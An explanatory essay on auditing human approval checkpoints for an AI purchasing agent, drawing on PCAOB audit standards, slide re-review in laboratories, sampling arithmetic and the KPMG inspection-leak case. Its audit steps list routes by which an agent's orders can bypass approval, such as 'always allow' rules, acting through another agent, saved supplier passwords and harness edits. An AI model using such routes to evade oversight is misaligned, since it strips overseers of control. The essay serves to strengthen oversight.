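The people who have authority to close a checkpoint or who plant the test requests usually work for the company that runs it, so a customer, insurer or regulator may want an opinion from somebody with less at stake. Auditors of company accounts have long had a similar task, since they must find out whether employees' approvals of payments are real checks. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for these auditors and inspects their work. Its rules concern errors in published accounts, but most of the methods would also work for auditing human approvals of an AI agent's actions.

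### Good design and actual use

The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing a company's internal controls, separates a control's design from its operation. The design is effective if the control would prevent or detect serious errors when competent people with the necessary authority follow it. The control operates effectively if such people do follow it.

A checkpoint's design fails if the screen doesn't show outstanding orders, and its operation fails if the screen shows everything but the approver answers in two seconds.

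An auditor can learn a lot about a control's design from a walkthrough, which means following one transaction from its start to the company's books, using the same documents and software as employees and questioning them along the way. Evidence about how the control operates has to cover a period of time. PCAOB inspectors have criticized auditors who tested a control partway through the year and then did no further work on it, not even asking questions, for the rest of the year. A software update can change an approval screen overnight, so an auditor of an agent's checkpoint should report results separately for each version.

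### Why a signature is weak evidence

Checking that somebody signed off on a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review works, according to PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2023 Inspection Activities* (2024). The auditor has to find out what the reviewer did and how precise the review was. For example, an approver who questions only orders above $5,000 will not catch a repeated order for $3,200.

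The most common fault the inspectors found in audits of internal controls was poor testing of controls that involve a review. They faulted audit teams that had not examined the steps a manager took to judge a forecast, had not tested whether the reports behind a control were accurate and complete, or had ignored gaps in the reviewer's information.

An earlier PCAOB standard, issued in 2004 and since replaced, describes a case much like an agent's checkpoint. An employee signs a bundle of papers to approve a payment, but she may have only glanced at them or not looked at all. If the signature isn't persuasive enough evidence that she reviewed them, the auditor should repeat the check, including the prices and sums. The auditor might also ask the employee what she looks for and how many errors she has found, and ask her supervisors whether they know of any she missed.

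*AS 2201* ranks the types of evidence from weakest to strongest: asking people, watching them work, inspecting documents, and having the auditor repeat the control. Asking is never enough on its own, and watching shows only what happens while the auditor is present.

The standard also notes that auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control fails than to conclude that it works. For example, if approvers approve all 20 planted fraudulent requests, their catch rate is very probably below 14%, which is bad enough to fail almost any checkpoint. If they refuse all 20, they could plausibly be missing up to 14% of frauds, which may be too many when the requests involve bank details.

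### What a month of approvals can hide

Suppose the purchasing agent's company still sends all 400 daily orders to its two approvers, who have 54 seconds for each and catch 15% of the bad ones. In 20 working days they receive 8,000 orders, 80 (1%) of them bad. They refuse 12 of the bad orders and, for simplicity, no good ones, so their approval rate is 99.85%. The rate would be 100% if they approved everything and 99% if they made no mistakes, so an auditor can learn very little from the rate alone.

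The approval rate can do more damage if a company uses it to decide how much freedom to give an agent. In a report from an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe graduated autonomy, in which an agent that proves reliable needs fewer approvals. This is sensible if somebody measures the agent's errors. But if the company treats approvals as proof of reliability, approvers who approve everything without checking will make the agent look nearly perfect, and the company will remove more checks. The auditor should ask for the evidence that justified removing each check.

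### Reviewing again without knowing the answer

In a blind re-review, a second person reviews a request without knowing what the first approver decided or how the request turned out. The auditor should include some refusals in the sample, because a sample of only approvals would reveal the first decision. The reviewer should start with the saved copy of the original screen and can then open other records. If the error was visible on the original screen, the approver missed it, but if it was visible only in the other records, the checkpoint's design may be at fault.

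Laboratories do something similar with cervical slides. The US rules that limit how many slides a person may read also require a supervisor or an experienced screener to review at least 10% of the gynecological cases that screeners called negative. Each year, the laboratory must count how many of these reviews changed a negative result to an abnormal one. New York's standard, from the state's Wadsworth Center (2016), applies the 10% to each screener separately. The laboratory must choose the cases at random from the whole caseload, including patients at increased risk of cervical cancer. The reviewed slides count toward the second reader's workload limit, so a laboratory can't add them to a full day's work.

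Negative slides need this review because a doctor may take no further action after a negative result, just as nobody may look at an order again after an approval. But the second reader is not blind if she knows every slide in the pile was called negative. A random tenth of the negative slides contains only about a tenth of the missed abnormalities, so the review is better at measuring screeners' accuracy than at protecting individual patients.

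For the purchasing agent, 10% of the month's 7,988 approvals would be about 800 orders, which would take 80 hours to review at six minutes each. An auditor might prefer to draw 300 at random. That sample would contain two or three bad orders on average, compared with three if the approvers were rubber stamps and about one if they caught 60% of bad orders. These numbers are too small to distinguish the three cases reliably. In each case, the sample would have a 22% to 25% chance of containing exactly two bad orders.

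The auditor will find more errors by sampling heavily where they are likely, such as orders from new suppliers, orders for unusual quantities and requests the approver answered within seconds. Suppose 400 of the approved orders have warning signs like these, and those 400 include half of the 68 bad orders that got through.

| Approved orders | Number | Bad orders | Sampled | Bad orders in the sample, on average | Orders that each sampled one represents |
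|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With warning signs | 400 | 34 | 200 | 17 | 2 |
| All others | 7,588 | 34 | 100 | 0.4 | 76 |

The same 300 reviews now turn up about 17 bad orders, enough to show what kinds of error the approvers miss. But the catch rate is still uncertain. If the 100 ordinary orders include no bad ones, the auditor will estimate that 34 bad orders got through, for a catch rate of 12 / (12 + 34), or 26%. If they include one, it represents 76 bad orders, and the estimate falls to 12 / (12 + 110), or 10%. The auditor therefore also needs planted requests, which measure the catch rate directly, at least for the kinds of error the auditor plants.

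Weighting a sample by risk also requires the auditor to know where the risk is, and choosing part of the sample at random protects against a wrong guess. The PCAOB selects some audits for inspection by risk and others at random. According to its *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025), inspectors expected to report that the audit firm had too little evidence for its opinion in 37% of the 2024 audits chosen by risk and 19% of those chosen at random. For 2023 the figures were 40% and 39%, so choosing by risk found almost no more of these failures than choosing at random.

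### When the reviewers disagree

The second reviewer makes mistakes too. Suppose she spots 80% of bad orders and wrongly objects to 2% of good ones. In the random sample of 300, she would object to about eight orders, only two of them bad. Counting every objection as a wrong approval would give an error rate of 2.7%, three times the true share.

An auditor who knows the reviewer's error rates can correct for them:

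true share of bad approvals = (share she objects to − her false objection rate) / (her catch rate − her false objection rate).

Here that is (2.7% − 2%) / (80% − 2%), or about 0.9%, which is right. But the result depends heavily on the 2% figure. If she actually objects to 2.7% of good orders rather than 2%, the auditor should expect eight objections even from a sample with no bad orders.

The auditor can measure the reviewer's error rates with planted requests, both good and bad, and ask a third person with access to all the records to settle disagreements. Some disagreements will remain, such as whether an office needs 40 boxes of toner. If two careful reviewers with full information disagree about 3% of orders, the auditor can't establish that exactly 1% were bad. The auditor should list the disputed orders separately and calculate the catch rate twice, once counting them as bad and once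 as good.

### The audit, step by step

The auditor starts by listing every way to bypass the checkpoint. The agent might place an order under an "always allow" rule, through another agent, or by logging in to a supplier's website with a saved password. A manager might have an emergency override. Reid and colleagues explain that approval checkpoints can be built into the agent's harness, the software that turns a model's output into actions. The auditor should read that software's change history and find out who can edit it, then try each bypass in a test copy of the system.

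Next, the auditor matches executed actions to approvals, starting from suppliers' invoices and bank statements rather than the approval log. Suppose suppliers received 8,050 orders during the month, but approvers approved only 7,988. Of the 62 extra orders, 57 went out under a forgotten rule that exempts small purchases from approval, and approvers had refused the other five. The auditor also checks that the quantities and account numbers in the approved orders match what the agent sent.

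An auditor can use the log to find the longest time an approver could have spent on each request, and compare it with the length of the request and the number of requests waiting. If approvers spent no longer on a new contract than on an order for a box of pens, or answered faster whenever the queue grew, they were probably not reading everything.

The auditor interviews the approvers without their manager present. Besides the questions in the 2004 standard, she should ask what happened the last time they refused something. She should check their answers where she can. If an approver says he always looks at outstanding orders, the log should show that he opened the list each time.

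After the interviews, the re-review and the planted requests, the auditor examines all 12 refusals to see whether they were justified and what happened next. The approvers caught 12 of the 80 bad orders, or 15%, but five of those reached suppliers anyway, so the checkpoint stopped only seven, or 9%. A report that gave only the catch rate would overstate how well the checkpoint worked.

The final report should give the results with their uncertainty. For example, it might state that the approvers refused 9 of 60 planted requests, a catch rate of 15% (95% confidence interval 8% to 26%), that 5 of 12 refused orders went ahead anyway, and that 57 orders never reached an approver. It should also give the period covered, the version of the approval screen and the kinds of error tested. A customer would learn almost nothing from a statement that "human oversight was in place", because it would be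 true even of a company with these results.

### Who could do it

The auditor needs to understand both the agent's software and the approvers' work, so the audit may take two people. Under the 2004 standard, auditors were not to rely on testing by anyone who lacked either competence or objectivity, however strong they were on the other. The standard also ruled out self-assessment by the people who perform a control. Its criteria for a tester's objectivity were whom the tester reports to, whether the tester has direct access to the board, and whether the company stops people from testing areas where they recently worked.

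Internal auditors who report to the board could do most of this audit, and they already know the company. An outside accounting firm is more independent of the managers, although the company still pays it. A security firm may be better at finding ways around the checkpoint, but if it also sells automated approval software, it has a financial incentive to conclude that human approvers are unreliable.

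The auditor needs the raw log, the saved screens, and records from banks and suppliers that the company cannot edit. She must also be free to interview approvers in private, choose her own sample, plant test requests without warning the approvers' manager, and report to someone above that manager. If the company refuses any of this access, she should state in her report what she could not check.

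Under current rules, this audit is mostly voluntary. Larger US public companies generally need an outside auditor's opinion on their financial controls, and a checkpoint on an agent's large payments could fall within that audit. But the auditor is looking for errors in the accounts, and buying toner the company doesn't need isn't one if the purchase is recorded correctly. The EU AI Act's oversight rules also don't require anyone to measure how many errors people catch. For now, this kind of audit will probably happen only when a board, customer or insurer insists on it.

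### How a company could game it

The accounting firm KPMG obtained advance information about which of its audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. A former PCAOB employee who had joined the firm supplied the list for 2015, and a serving PCAOB official leaked some of the 2016 selections, according to the Justice Department's *Former KPMG Executive Sentenced*. KPMG staff then reviewed those audits again in what prosecutors called a "stealth program". According to an SEC order, they revised the audit papers after the firm had issued its reports, and its 2016 inspection results improved substantially. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, and the SEC also found that many of its auditors had cheated on internal training exams, according to *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019).

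A company that knew which approvals an auditor would examine could add reasons after the fact, along with notes of phone calls that never took place. The auditor should secure a copy of the log before choosing the sample, and keep the choice secret. The PCAOB gives audit firms no say in which audits it inspects. It is also cutting the time they have to finalize their files from 45 days to 14, partly to reduce the opportunity for improper changes. Approval software can lock each entry as soon as it is made.

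The company could also behave well only while the auditor is there, for example by shortening the queue for a month or putting its best approver on duty. The auditor can make this harder by examining earlier months without notice and by changing the tests from year to year, a practice the 2004 standard required. More subtly, the company could move difficult orders to an "always allow" rule, so that the approvers see only easy ones and their catch rate rises. The auditor will notice this if she counts the bad orders that never reached an approver as well as those an approver missed.

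The auditor may also become lenient. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) reports that the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies at the four largest US accounting firms fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. With 64 audits inspected at each firm, the drop is very unlikely to be due to luck. The firms may have improved, but the SEC had also replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The post suggests leniency but acknowledges that any answer is speculative because the inspection process is confidential.

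A low number of audit findings is as ambiguous as a high approval rate, because it can mean that the checkpoint works well or that the auditor accepts everything. A board that hires an auditor could find out which by adding to the records a few approvals it knows were wrong and seeing whether the auditor reports them.
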